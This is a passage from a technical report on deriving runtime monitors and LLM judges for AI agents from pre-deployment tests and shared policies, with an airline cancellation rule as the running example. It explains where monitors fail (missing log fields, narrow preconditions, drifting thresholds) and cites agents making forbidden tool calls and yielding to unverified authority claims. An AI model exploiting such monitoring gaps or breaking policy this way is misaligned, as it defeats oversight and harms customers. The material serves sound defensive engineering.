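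Most of that collapse came from one instruction, which forbids the agent from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures rose to 59%, 26% and 19%. So how severe the result is depends heavily on whether a team treats this instruction as a safety requirement or a formatting rule.

The library omitted every rule that needed facts from the benchmark's database. That would exclude most of the airline's fare conditions. A monitor can check the login rule from the order of events alone, but it can check whether an 18-hour-old booking qualifies only if the trace includes the booking time and the ticket type.

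### A shared formula needs a shared event record

Kekatos and colleagues show that the fragile part of the process is the formula and events supplied to the monitoring software, rather than the software itself. They ran the STAC rules through four monitoring programs, including one with a mathematically verified algorithm. Given the same formula and events, all four flagged the same number of traces, 347.

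Preparing the events was less reliable. An early version treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, which wrongly matched tools for the messaging service Slack. It also misclassified some tools that only look things up. Correcting these two mistakes raised recall on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% without any change to the formulas. When the researchers tried four ways of sorting tool names into actions, the share of harmless runs flagged ranged from 26% to 44%, so two teams using the same formula could still differ by that much.

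Ferrando gives a condition for when a record contains enough information. Let obs(τ) be the part of a trace τ that reaches the monitor, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict. The record is sufficient if, for any two possible traces τ and τ′:

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor can enforce a rule only if any two traces that look the same to it deserve the same verdict. Suppose the airline's log records logins and cancellations but not logouts. A conversation in which the customer logged out before the cancellation then looks the same as one in which they stayed logged in. Only the first breaks the rule, so no monitor that reads only this log can enforce it, whatever its formula.

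Ferrando demonstrated the problem with a rule that an agent may send a report on an incident only after somebody has approved a report on that incident. The test contained six forbidden requests and two valid ones. With the full record, the system decided all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers, the system let one forbidden report through because it counted approval for one incident as approval for another. When the monitor received events only from the connection to outside tools, it blocked both valid reports because the approvals had happened elsewhere. An incomplete record can therefore lead the system to allow forbidden reports or block valid ones, but eight constructed requests cannot establish how often this happens.

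The airline's monitor would make the same two mistakes if its events lacked customer identifiers or left out logins through the app.

One tool call can make several facts true at once. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn that a record must place these facts at a single point in time. Otherwise, a monitor that moves forward one step per event will silently stretch its time windows.

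Grouping can also change the verdict of the airline's rule. A single tool call might check a customer's passcode and cancel the booking. The call passes if the test log records both facts together, because auth(k) is then true at the moment of cancellation. The same call fails if the live log records them as two events with the cancellation first.

Filtering has a similar effect on rules that count steps. Ferrando's main experiment required an approval within the last six events that the monitor received. If the live system drops routine diagnostic events to save storage, fewer events separate an old approval from the action, so the approval may count as recent. A limit in minutes avoids this if the timestamps are accurate.

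*Formal Runtime Verification* proposes that benchmarks support such rules by recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the actor, the object, the session, an approval identifier, and the state before and after. The airline's rule needs fewer fields. Its record must identify the customer, session and booking, give the time, distinguish attempted from completed cancellations, and include logins and logouts from every system that handles them. The booking's age and ticket type should come from the airline's database, because an agent's statement is not evidence that a fare is refundable.

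The release test and the monitor should therefore share both the formula and the code that turns raw logs into events. If test and production logs have different formats, each needs its own parser, and the engineers should check that both parsers produce the same events from the same conversation. A change to either parser can alter what the rule means, so it needs the same review as a change to the 12-hour limit.

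## Turning test properties into runtime monitors

Contracts and temporal rules both require engineers to write a new specification. A team that already has tests can try to derive the monitor from them instead, because every test contains a criterion for correctness. This is easiest when the test checks a general rule rather than one expected answer.

### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks an example, such as whether reversing the list [1, 2, 3] gives [3, 2, 1]. A property-based test states a rule for all inputs, such as "reversing a list twice gives back the original list", and a program chooses the inputs. Claessen and Hughes (2000) presented QuickCheck, a tool for this that programmers have since imitated in many languages. The developer writes the property as a function that returns true or false for a given input, and supplies a generator that produces random inputs. By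 default, QuickCheck runs the property on 100 inputs and reports a counterexample if it finds one.

Random counterexamples often contain irrelevant detail, so later versions of QuickCheck shrink them. The tool tries smaller inputs similar to the failing one, keeps any that also fail, and stops when it can't find a smaller input that fails. Hughes, in *Specification Based Testing with QuickCheck*, gives the example of a developer who mistakenly writes a property stating that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. However long the first failing list is, QuickCheck shrinks it to [0, 1].

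Shrinking can also reveal a mistake in the property. Erlang Factory's *EUC2009 QuickCheck* (2009), a set of conference slides, includes a test of the property that deleting a number from a list leaves no copies of it. The property failed after 346 tests, when QuickCheck deleted 2 from [−7, −13, −15, 2, 2]. The shrunken list, [2, 2], makes it obvious that the function deletes only the first copy. The property holds only for lists without duplicates, so the slides add that as a precondition.

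Like AutoTest, QuickCheck discards generated inputs that break a precondition, which can leave a poor set of tests. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list. Short random lists are much more likely to be in order than long ones, so in one run only 19 of the 100 accepted lists had more than one element. They recommend writing a generator that produces ordered lists directly.

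### Why the property carries over but the generator does not

Colombo and colleagues divide a test into an oracle and a generator that imitates the user and the environment. After release, real customers provide the inputs, so the generator is no longer needed. Running it on a live booking system would mean making and cancelling fake bookings. The property that the oracle checks is still useful for deciding whether the system handled each real input correctly.

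Claessen and Hughes say that random testing works best when the test data have the same distribution as the actual data. Testers usually have to guess this distribution, but checking the property on live traffic removes the need to guess.

However, a test property can become a runtime monitor only if it doesn't depend on information from the generator. For example, checking that the agent cancels any qualifying booking the customer wants to cancel requires knowing what the customer wants, so this check has to stay in the test or be given to an LLM judge.

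### From a test automaton to a monitor

Many properties concern a series of calls. Hughes, in *Testing the Hard Stuff and Staying Sane*, tests such properties with a simplified model of the system. His example is a buffer that returns items in the order they went in. For the "get" operation, the developer writes a precondition (the buffer is not empty), a postcondition (the result is the oldest item in the model) and an update to the model (remove that item).

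In *Combining Testing and Runtime Verification Techniques*, Falzon and Pace translate tests of this kind into monitors for Larva, a runtime verification tool. They start from a QuickCheck automaton, a diagram of states joined by transitions. Each transition has a precondition, a call, a postcondition and an action that updates the test's records if the postcondition holds.

One of their examples tests a communication channel. Each "transmit" call adds one to a count of unacknowledged messages. While the count is above zero, the test may call "receive". That call must not time out, and the test then subtracts one from the count. The test may close the channel only when the count is zero, and any acknowledgement after the channel closes is a violation.

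The automaton both generates and judges. QuickCheck follows random transitions whose preconditions hold, which produces a series of calls, and it uses the postconditions to decide whether each call worked. The monitor has to do the judging without making any calls. It sees an event when a call begins and another when it ends, so Falzon and Pace turn each transition into three steps:

1. When the call begins, the monitor checks the precondition. If it holds, the monitor saves the call's identifier.
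2. The monitor ignores everything until that same call ends.
3. The monitor then checks the postcondition. If it holds, the monitor performs the action and moves to the next state. If not, it reports a violation.

If an event fits none of the transitions, the monitor moves to an idle state and reports nothing from then on.

The identifier is necessary because calls can contain other calls. A function that computes the factorial of 2 by calling itself produces six events: begin 2, begin 1, begin 0, end 0, end 1, end 2. A monitor that took the first "end" as the end of the outer call would check the postcondition too early. Matching the arguments isn't enough, since a function can call itself with the same argument. Counting the open calls also fails, because another process may be running the same function. Falzon and Pace automatically rewrite each function so that every call carries a unique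 number.

They prove that the automaton and the monitor agree in both directions. If a series of calls fails the test, the monitor reports a violation on any matching series of events, and if the monitor reports a violation, the matching series of calls fails the test. The proof assumes that the automaton and the monitor start from the same system state and that a call's effect depends only on that state and its arguments. It doesn't show that the tests included the calls that customers will make.

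Falzon and Pace applied the translation to Riak, a distributed database. They converted several properties of their own and one that came with Riak. They report no fault counts, false alarm rate or overhead measurements, so the study shows that the translation can work on a real system but not how useful the monitors are.

Falzon and Pace describe difficulties in turning test properties into monitors. One property saved a copy of every object the test stored and compared it with what the database later returned. On a live system, other processes also store objects, and the monitor would have no copy of those unless it watched every process. Another property contained a fixed number of required acknowledgements, which could be wrong for a live request. Falzon and Pace recommend reading such values from the running system. They also found some rules easier to write directly as monitors than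 as QuickCheck automata.

### The airline rule as a generated test

To convert the airline's rule, an engineer first has to choose calls that exist in both testing and production. The agent's turn is a better choice than the cancellation tool because calling the tool directly would bypass the agent, as with the contract test. The turn begins when the customer's message arrives, includes any tool calls, and ends when the agent replies.

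| Call | Precondition | Postcondition | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| log_in(c) | none | none | record that c is logged in |
| log_out(c) | none | none | record that c is logged out |
| agent_turn(c, message) | none | for every booking cancelled during the turn: c is logged in, the booking belongs to c, and a fare condition holds | none |

The generator creates customers and bookings and then picks a random series of these calls, with a language model writing the customer's messages. It should pick many booking ages close to the limit, because the airline's old and new rules differ for bookings between 12 and 24 hours old. If it picked ages evenly from the past year, only one in 730 would fall in that range, and a run of 100 tests would have an 87% chance of containing no such booking.

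Suppose a generated customer logs in, asks about baggage, logs out, logs in again and persuades the agent to cancel a 17-hour-old economy booking by mentioning a confirmation email. Shrinking might reduce this to one login and one message about a booking just over 12 hours old. Since the agent doesn't always respond the same way, the test should try each smaller version several times before rejecting it.

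In production, the translated monitor saves an identifier when the agent's turn begins and checks the same postcondition when the turn ends. If the agent has cancelled an 18-hour-old economy booking that meets no other fare condition, the monitor reports a violation. As with contracts and temporal rules, one edit to the 12-hour limit changes both the test and the monitor.

The preconditions in the table are empty because adding one can hide a violation from both the test and the monitor. For example, a tester might reasonably add "c is logged in" as a precondition of the agent's turn, since most conversations start that way. QuickCheck would then never generate a stranger who asks for a cancellation. The monitor would also go idle as soon as a real stranger sent a message, and would miss the violation it was built to catch. Falzon and Pace warn that stronger preconditions can produce monitors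 that are too weak. Comparing the two checks would not reveal the gap, because both have it.

Simultaneous events cause another problem. In the test, each call finishes before the next begins, but a real customer can log out in the app while the agent is still working on a reply. The translated monitor ignores all other events during the turn, so if the agent then cancels a booking, the monitor still has the customer recorded as logged in. The proof doesn't cover this case because the logout changes the system's state from outside the call. The postcondition can avoid the problem by looking up the login status at the moment of cancellation, using a rule over the whole history like the one in the previous section.

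### Deriving monitors from ordinary tests

Tests that check fixed examples are harder to convert into runtime monitors than properties are, but large systems have thousands of these conventional tests. Lou and colleagues (2022) found that in many of the silent failures they studied, an existing test covered the broken guarantee. They later built a tool, T2C, that derives runtime checkers from existing tests.

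The researchers first read 210 randomly chosen tests from six distributed systems. Of these, 183 used assertions, which stop the test if a condition is false. The researchers judged that 65% of the 183 could be generalised to production, because the expected value was easy to work out from the rest of the test and the condition was not limited to a special configuration. In 20%, the test compared the result with a hard-coded constant that nothing in the test explained.

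One test that T2C can convert comes from the file system HDFS, where a snapshot of a file must stay the same when somebody later adds to the file. The test creates a file, takes a snapshot, adds data and asserts that the snapshot still has its original length. T2C converts it as follows:

1. It works backwards from the assertion and copies only the statements needed to evaluate it, such as reading the snapshot. These become a function whose inputs include the file name and the original length.
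2. It runs the test and records which operations the system performed before the assertion. This sequence becomes the checker's precondition.
3. It replaces specific names with symbols, using the same symbol wherever the same value appeared. The precondition then applies to any file, as long as the snapshot and the additions concern the same one.
4. It tries small changes to the sequence, such as repeating an operation, because a live user may add to the file several times.
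5. It discards any checker that doesn't run, fails in its own original test or raises an alarm during other tests that pass.

In production, T2C monitors the system's operations. When they match a precondition, it calls the checker with the actual file names. It reports violations but does not block anything.

Lou and colleagues ran T2C on four systems with 12,302 tests in total. They selected 2,172 that tested the behaviour of the whole system and had useful assertions. T2C turned 672 of these (31%) into verified checkers. Most of the losses came in the last step, where about two thirds of the complete checkers failed. The 65% from the reading study therefore overestimates what the tool can convert.

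To see whether the checkers worked, the researchers reproduced 20 silent failures that users had reported. None of the 672 checkers came from a test that could already reproduce one of these failures. The researchers also compared the checkers with three other kinds of runtime checker.

| Runtime checker | Failures caught (of 20) | Average false alarm rate | Average loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
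| T2C | 15 | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| Existing tests, run in production nearly unchanged | 1 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
| Rules inferred from the values of variables | 3 | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Rules about the order of events, inferred from past failures | 5 | 10.2% | 1.8% |

T2C detected failures in a median of 0.188 seconds. Developers had written the tests behind the successful checkers an average of 3.9 years before the failures. Those tests already contained the knowledge needed to catch the failures, but tied it to particular file names and inputs.

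The false alarm rate is the share of checks that raised an alarm during 30 minutes of random activity with no real failure. For T2C, it ranged from 0.6% in the database HBase to 3.2% in HDFS. Comparing these rates with the 47.4% for nearly unchanged tests unfairly favors T2C, because T2C had already discarded its noisy checkers. When Lou and colleagues also filtered the nearly unchanged tests, the tests' average rate fell to about 0.6%, lower than T2C's. T2C's main advantage is that it caught 15 failures, while the nearly unchanged tests caught one.

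Even a low false alarm rate can produce many alarms. T2C raised 785 false alarms in the four half-hour runs. Nearly all of the 403 in ZooKeeper came from checkers based on two tests, so switching off a few bad checkers would remove many of them.

T2C missed five failures. Lou and colleagues give three reasons: no test covered the broken behaviour, a related test had no useful assertion, or the test was too tangled to generalise. They don't say which reason applies to each failure. In one case, HBase failed to apply a change to a table's settings. The researchers wrote a short new test, and T2C turned it into a checker that caught the failure. This shows that better tests can produce better monitors, but the researchers already knew what the test had to catch.

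The rules about the order of events caught three of the five failures that T2C missed. Using both would have caught 18 of the 20 failures but also raised more false alarms.

### Using a language model for the conversion

T2C can't always determine why a test expects a particular value. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues) gives the example of a test that adds the number 1 to an empty list and asserts that the list's length is 1. The expected value could be the number added, a constant or the count of items. A tool that chose the first would expect a length of 5 after 5 was added.

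FlyCatcher gives the test to a language model, which can use names, comments and related tests to infer what the test is meant to check. The model first marks the calls that change the system's state. It then writes a checker that runs after each of those calls and keeps its own simplified record of the state, called shadow state.

In ZooKeeper, for example, a test adds a child to a record, removes it and asserts that the record has no children. According to Souza and colleagues, T2C turns this test into a checker that always checks for zero children. FlyCatcher's checker keeps its own set of names, adding a name when the program adds a child and deleting it when the program removes the child, and compares that set with the one ZooKeeper returns. FlyCatcher's checker caught an artificial bug that the existing tests had missed, in which ZooKeeper always returned an empty set.

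FlyCatcher doesn't show the model the code of the tested functions when asking it to write a checker, because the model might copy the code along with any mistakes. FlyCatcher then compiles the checker and runs it during other tests. If either step fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. This feedback mattered more than the choice of model. With Claude Sonnet 4, FlyCatcher produced 48 usable checkers from 400 tests without feedback and 334 with it. With GPT-4o, it produced 18 and 256. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

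Souza and colleagues judged correctness by switching on all the validated checkers and running each system's full test suite. They counted a checker as correct if it caused no failures. With Claude Sonnet 4, FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers, of which 300 passed. That is about 3.4 times the 88 passing checkers T2C produced from the same 400 tests. The published ratio of 2.6 matches the 231 correct checkers FlyCatcher produced with GPT-4o.

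This definition of "correct" measures false alarms but not whether the checker catches bugs. A checker that asserted only that a list's length is never negative would pass. The method also treats the current program as correct. If the program has a bug that every test misses, a good checker may raise an alarm while those tests run, and FlyCatcher will then prompt the model to revise the checker. T2C would discard such a checker for the same reason.

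The researchers measured detection separately by making small artificial changes to ZooKeeper's code. The original tests did not detect 1,822 of these changes. When the researchers reran the tests with FlyCatcher's checkers on, the checkers caught 26 of the 1,822, or 1.4%. That figure understates how well the checkers detect faults, because 18 of the 30 missed changes that the researchers examined had no effect on behaviour. The other 12 introduced faults that the tests never triggered. If those 30 are typical, the checkers caught about 3.5% of the changes that affected behaviour.

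T2C's checkers caught five of the same 26 changes, which is the basis for the claim that FlyCatcher detects 5.2 times as many errors. But Souza and colleagues tested T2C only on changes that FlyCatcher had already caught. The comparison therefore omits any changes that only T2C could catch, so FlyCatcher's true advantage may be smaller.

False alarms were rare. In ZooKeeper, 169 of about 5.5 million checks failed, and in the database Cassandra none of 37,600 did. Converting a test cost an average of $0.60 with Claude Sonnet 4. The checkers were slower than T2C's, adding 2.7% to the running time of ZooKeeper's tests, 17.3% to Cassandra's and 40.3% to HBase's. Souza and colleagues expect a smaller slowdown in normal use, because they measured only the test files most affected by the checkers.

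### What a test leaves out

Converting the airline's test about the 18-hour-old booking into a monitor can go wrong because the test doesn't record which details make its assertion correct. The test gives the agent one customer and one economy booking without insurance, and correctly asserts that this booking is still active at the end. If a tool replaced only the customer's name and the booking number with symbols, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever anyone cancelled an 18-hour-old booking, even a business-class booking that qualifies for cancellation. If the tool also generalised the age, the monitor would flag every cancellation.

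Colombo and colleagues suggest that testers record this information. For the $1 payment test described earlier, the tester would record the range of amounts that the system should treat the same way, and a tool could then build a monitor for all of them. For the airline, the tester would record that the assertion holds for any booking older than 12 hours that meets none of the other fare conditions, which is almost the property itself.

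*Teralizer* (2025) describes a way to fill in part of this information automatically. The software works out which other inputs would take the same path through the program as the original test, then generates a property-based test for all of them. Because the software derives the specification from the program's own code, the new test can detect later changes in behaviour but would probably miss an existing mistake. The approach also doesn't suit decisions made by a language model, because they don't follow a readable path through ordinary code.

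A precondition that is too narrow is harder to notice than one that is too broad. Lou and colleagues note that a developer may use the same value twice in a test by coincidence. T2C then requires the two values to match every time. In the airline's case, a tester might give the customer who writes to the agent and the passenger on the ticket the same name. The resulting checker would never run for someone who had booked a ticket for a relative, so it could not raise an alarm in that case.

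Some assertions also change the system they check. Suppose a test confirms a cancellation by trying to cancel the same booking again and expecting an error. If the first attempt silently failed on the live system, the monitor's check would cancel the booking. T2C stops copying statements when it reaches an operation it recognises as state-changing, using both automatic analysis and a list supplied by developers. FlyCatcher rejects a checker if it calls a function already marked as state-changing. Neither method catches every such operation, and Lou and colleagues suggest running the checkers in an isolated environment as an extra precaution. For the airline, giving the monitor read-only access to the bookings database would prevent it from cancelling bookings.

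### When the test changes

If the team doesn't regenerate a monitor from its test after every change, the monitor is a second copy of the rule, and the airline could again end up with a 12-hour rule in the test and a 24-hour rule in the monitor.

Falzon and Pace's translation follows fixed rules, so it can run every time engineers build the software. T2C takes much longer because it runs the test suite repeatedly. A full conversion took about 2.3 hours for ZooKeeper and 13.6 hours for HDFS, so it is practical to run overnight but not after every edit.

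FlyCatcher takes a median of 15 seconds per successful checker, but the language model may write a different checker each time. An engineer who changes one number in a test could therefore get a monitor that also differs in other ways. Before replacing the old monitor, the engineer should run both versions on the same recorded traces and check that their verdicts differ only where the rule has changed.

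## Sharing a property that only a model can judge

Contracts, temporal rules and converted tests all need conditions that ordinary code can evaluate, such as the age of a booking. Some of the airline's rules can't be reduced to such conditions, including the rule that the agent must not give in to unverified claims of authority. For example, a customer might claim to be an airport duty manager who has already approved a refund. If the agent then tries to cancel a booking that doesn't qualify, the contract on the cancellation tool will block the call. But the agent could instead promise the refund in the chat or reveal another passenger's flight, and no field in the trace would record that it had given in. A person or a model has to read the conversation to judge whether it did.

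### What the two checks can share

The release test and the monitor can still have a single source, but what they share varies.

| What the team shares | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The policy text, read by two models | The wording of the rule | Each model's interpretation, the transcript it receives, the threshold |
| One judge, with the same prompt and settings at both stages | The wording and the model that interprets it | The transcript, the threshold, chance, later changes by the model's provider |
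| One judge's labels, which train a cheaper live classifier | The judge's decisions on the training examples | Decisions on unfamiliar cases, policy edits since training, the threshold |

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a conversation as separate inputs and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI later published a set of teen safety policies (2026) as ready-made prompts for these models. The airline could keep its authority rule in a similar file that both checks load, so one edit would update both.

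Using one judge at both stages also removes differences in interpretation between models, but both checks then make the same mistakes. In *PROBE* (2026), two researchers and an LLM judge each decided whether agents had broken written policies in 207 instances. The researchers found 42 violations, while the judge flagged 159. The judge missed only four violations, but 121 of its flags were wrong. With this judge at both stages, the test and monitor results could agree closely even if most of the flags in each were false.

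### How well models apply a policy in the prompt

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably models apply policy text. The benchmark has 1,000 invented conversations on ten subjects, including privacy and fraud. Each comes with three policies. The first consists of rules that a model can check separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that some rules depend on others. The third rewrites the dependent rules in the vocabulary of a fictional regulatory framework, so the model has to learn new definitions from the prompt.

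The model must list every rule the chatbot broke. The table shows results for GPT-5.5, the best model overall, and for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5: whole list correct | GPT-5.5: rule disagreement | Safeguard model: whole list correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 10.3% | 38.6% |
| Dependent rules | 28.7 | 35.3% | 15.3% | 2.0% |
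| New framework | 33.0 | 12.9% | 30.8% | 0.2% |

Rule disagreement is the number of rules the model wrongly listed or left out, divided by the number of rules on either its list or the correct one.

One conversation closely resembles the airline's problem. A user wants to store voice recordings without asking for consent each time, and says a boss claims a research exemption. The chatbot replies that "authority claims like that need verification", then assumes the claim is legitimate and describes a suitable database. Under the single rules, describing the database is a violation. Under the dependent rules, the boss's involvement lifts that ban, but the chatbot must explicitly warn that the claim needs independent legal verification, and the answer key marks its remark as too weak. In the fictional framework, the chatbot must also name a formal verification procedure. A policy that said only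 "do not give in to unverified claims of authority" would leave a judge to choose among these standards.

Getting the whole list right is hard, because one mistake among dozens of rules fails the case. If a model judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all 16 single rules right in about 52% of cases (0.96¹⁶) and all 29 dependent rules right in about 31%. Both figures are close to GPT-5.5's results, so the longer list may explain most of its drop between those two levels. The same calculation gives 26% for 33 rules, twice what GPT-5.5 achieved on the new frameworks, so the unfamiliar definitions must have caused difficulty too. The safeguard model's fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is also far too large for list length to explain.

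The safeguard model's score on dependent rules rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and organised the relevant parts of the policy for it. A team with a small live guard could therefore work out in advance which exceptions apply to each rule, though checking rules separately takes one model call per rule.

*SafePyramid* has no human baseline, and its answer key comes from a majority vote of three language models. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed, but some of the apparent errors may still be mistakes in the key. Newer models still have trouble with simpler policies. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden tool calls in over 98% of threat episodes without the policy and in 13% to 15% with it. When separate guards, including GPT-6 Luna, read the policy and checked the calls, violations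 still got through in 10% to 17% of episodes. A guard trained for the task reduced this to about 8%, but the guards were not compared at the same rate of wrongly rejected calls.

### Whether the same text produces the same verdicts

Two models can share a policy's text, each apply it fairly well, and still often disagree about which conversations break it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave several judge models the same policy and the same records of agent behaviour. Pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of the records.

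Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy and had three annotators confirm that the meaning had not changed. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, beyond the 5% that changed when the researchers reran the same prompt. This matters for the airline, whose cancellation policy is mostly exceptions. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one had a larger effect, changing 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. These results don't support the researchers' claim that judges react with "comparable strength" to harmless rewording and real changes in strictness.

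The more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol changed 6.3% of its verdicts between identical runs, and harmless rewording caused no additional changes. A stronger judge may therefore solve the wording problem without removing random variation. With a weaker judge, the pre-deployment test and the runtime monitor should load identical text, character for character. Even version numbers and review notes in the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, including chance variation, so the version number should go in the log, not the prompt.

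The release test and the monitor can also differ in the code that reads the judge's answer. Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted answers to 153 of the reworded prompts. Its rate of extra changes was 7.6% when the researchers excluded those answers and 26.6% when they counted each one as a changed verdict. If a release test treats an unreadable answer as a failure and the monitor treats it as a pass, the two checks will give different results even with the same model and policy.

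### Training a live classifier on a judge's labels

A large judge may be too slow or expensive to read every live conversation. Instead, the team can have it label stored conversations under the written policy, then train a small classifier to reproduce the labels, a method called distillation. *SAGE* (2026) describes using distillation to evaluate search results. Engineers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a larger judge's answers, using the same prompt structure and output format for both. The large judge cost about 92 times as much to run as the small model.

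A conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI puts it. It learns a pattern from labelled examples, so editing the policy file doesn't change it. If the airline decides that promising a refund now counts as giving in, the release judge will apply the new rule at once, but the live classifier will apply the old one until someone relabels the examples and retrains it. This is the same problem as the 12-hour and 24-hour one, but here an engineer can't find the outdated rule by searching a file. The classifier's record should therefore name the policy version used to label its examples.

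An off-the-shelf guard has a similar problem because its maker chose the labels. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard 3 caught about 70% of cybersecurity violations but only 7.5% of those in code generation.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), Sandoval and Topcu corrected such guards without retraining them. They compared three existing classifiers with an LLM judge that applied a written policy. Across two datasets, the classifiers agreed with the judge on 79% to 93% of items. The researchers then trained small statistical models, called probes, on the judge's labels. Each probe uses a classifier's internal activity to estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong under the policy. If that probability exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict. Agreement rose to between 92% and 94.5%, and the probes caught 29% to 81%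 of the violations that the classifiers had passed.

One of the policy's clauses, which is close to the airline's rule, treats an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Two of the classifiers had no training on this clause, and on one dataset they caught about 12 percentage points fewer violations of it than of clauses they had been trained on. The probes reduced that gap to 1.8 points or less.

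The corrections also passed on the judge's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the results against human labels, agreement improved in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset. In the other two, the classifier had initially agreed with the human labels more often than the judge did, and the corrections lowered its agreement towards the judge's level.

A test set labelled by the judge would hide this loss. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe* (2026) points out that scores on such a set measure only agreement with the judge, so it uses an independently labelled test set. The best teacher it found, Llama Guard 3, scored only 0.517 on that set, where a perfect score is 1. A student that copied this teacher exactly would also score 0.517, but it would score 1 on a test set labelled by the teacher.

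### Why most live flags can be wrong

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 tool calls. The guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable calls. As the AgentDojo figures showed, precision depends on how common violations are. If v is the share of calls that are violations, r the share of violations the guard catches and f the share of acceptable calls it wrongly flags, then:

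precision = r·v / (r·v + f·(1 − v))

The next table applies Ray's rates to 100,000 calls.

| | Half are violations | One in 1,000 is a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50,000 | 100 |
| Violations flagged | 42,500 | 85 |
| Acceptable calls flagged | 4,500 | 8,991 |
| Precision | 90.4% | 0.9% |

The guard, the policy and both error rates are the same in each column. With a balanced release test, a team would find that nine out of ten flags were correct, but after launch fewer than one in a hundred would be. For half the live flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the guard could wrongly flag only 0.085% of acceptable calls, about a hundredth of its measured rate.

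Judging from the published percentages, the 9% represents three wrong flags among about 33 acceptable calls, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. Even at 2%, only about 4% of live flags would be correct. On another benchmark, Ray found that the guard caught 54% of violations while wrongly flagging 10% of acceptable requests.

Error rates can also change between testing and live use. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a study of flaws in automated software builds, gives an example. Based on the benchmark error rates and the share of flawed builds in a set of historical records, the expected precision was 77.9%. The observed precision was 71.7%, partly because the false alarm rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%. An airline should therefore measure false alarms on its own live conversations before relying on a calculation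 like the one above.

### A threshold for each stage

An earlier example used a threshold of 0.3 for the release test and 0.8 for the monitor. The next table shows the drawbacks of each threshold, using invented error rates for one evaluator and assuming that 100 of 100,000 live conversations a day are violations.

| | Flag at 0.3 or above | Flag at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 95% | 60% |
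| Acceptable conversations flagged | 20% | 0.1% |
| Precision when half are violations | 82.6% | 99.8% |
| Live flags per day | 20,075 | 160 |
| Live precision | 0.5% | 37.5% |
| Live violations missed per day | 5 | 40 |

The lower threshold suits the release test. Engineers can read every flag from a few hundred test conversations, and a missed violation may mean shipping an agent that obeys anyone who claims to be a manager. In production, nobody can read 20,000 flags a day, so the operations team would choose the higher threshold.

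False alarms do even more harm in a live control, because each one blocks a customer. In one set of office tasks that Ray ran, planted attacks never succeeded, with or without a guard. The guard still blocked 85% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The shared specification should therefore record a threshold for each stage, along with the reason for it. The airline's entry might look like this:

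```
property: no giving in to unverified authority claims
policy text: version 7

release test
  evaluator: large judge
  fail at: 0.3
  aim: miss at most 5% of violations

runtime monitor
  evaluator: small classifier, labels from policy version 7
  flag at: 0.8
  aim: at most 200 flags a day
```

The aims are necessary because a score of 0.8 from one model may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models that decide when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the models. An engineer who replaces the monitor's model should therefore keep the aim and measure a new threshold.

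Recording both thresholds also helps when someone compares the checks. If both stages use the same evaluator, only scores between the thresholds should get different verdicts, so different verdicts on a conversation that scores 0.9 would point to a fault.

*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, describes how to choose a live threshold. The check first runs in shadow mode, where it records verdicts but takes no action. After it has processed a few hundred cases, clinicians who did not write the rules review a sample that includes extra cases near the threshold. The owner of the rules then weighs false alarms against misses and records the chosen threshold and the reason for it in the specification. If the rules or the model change, the process starts again.

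A few hundred ordinary cases may still be too narrow a sample. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set thresholds that raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, but flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's on new kinds of legitimate request. The airline's shadow period should therefore include group bookings, travel agents and real staff, who may make valid claims of authority.

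The team also needs enough known violations. Ray used a method that limits the expected miss rate to a target δ. It ranks the n known violations by score, counts up (n + 1)·δ places from the lowest, rounded down, and sets the threshold at that score. With a 5% target and fewer than 19 known violations, the count rounds down to zero, and the method can guarantee the target only by blocking everything. This happened with all 23 judges in Ray's main test.

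Some judges produce scores that leave almost no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that reasons before answering and found that 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly zero or one. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch violations. The scores of a simpler guard that gave only a label matched its accuracy much better. A team that wants different thresholds should check how a judge's scores are spread before choosing it.

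### What a cheaper live check loses

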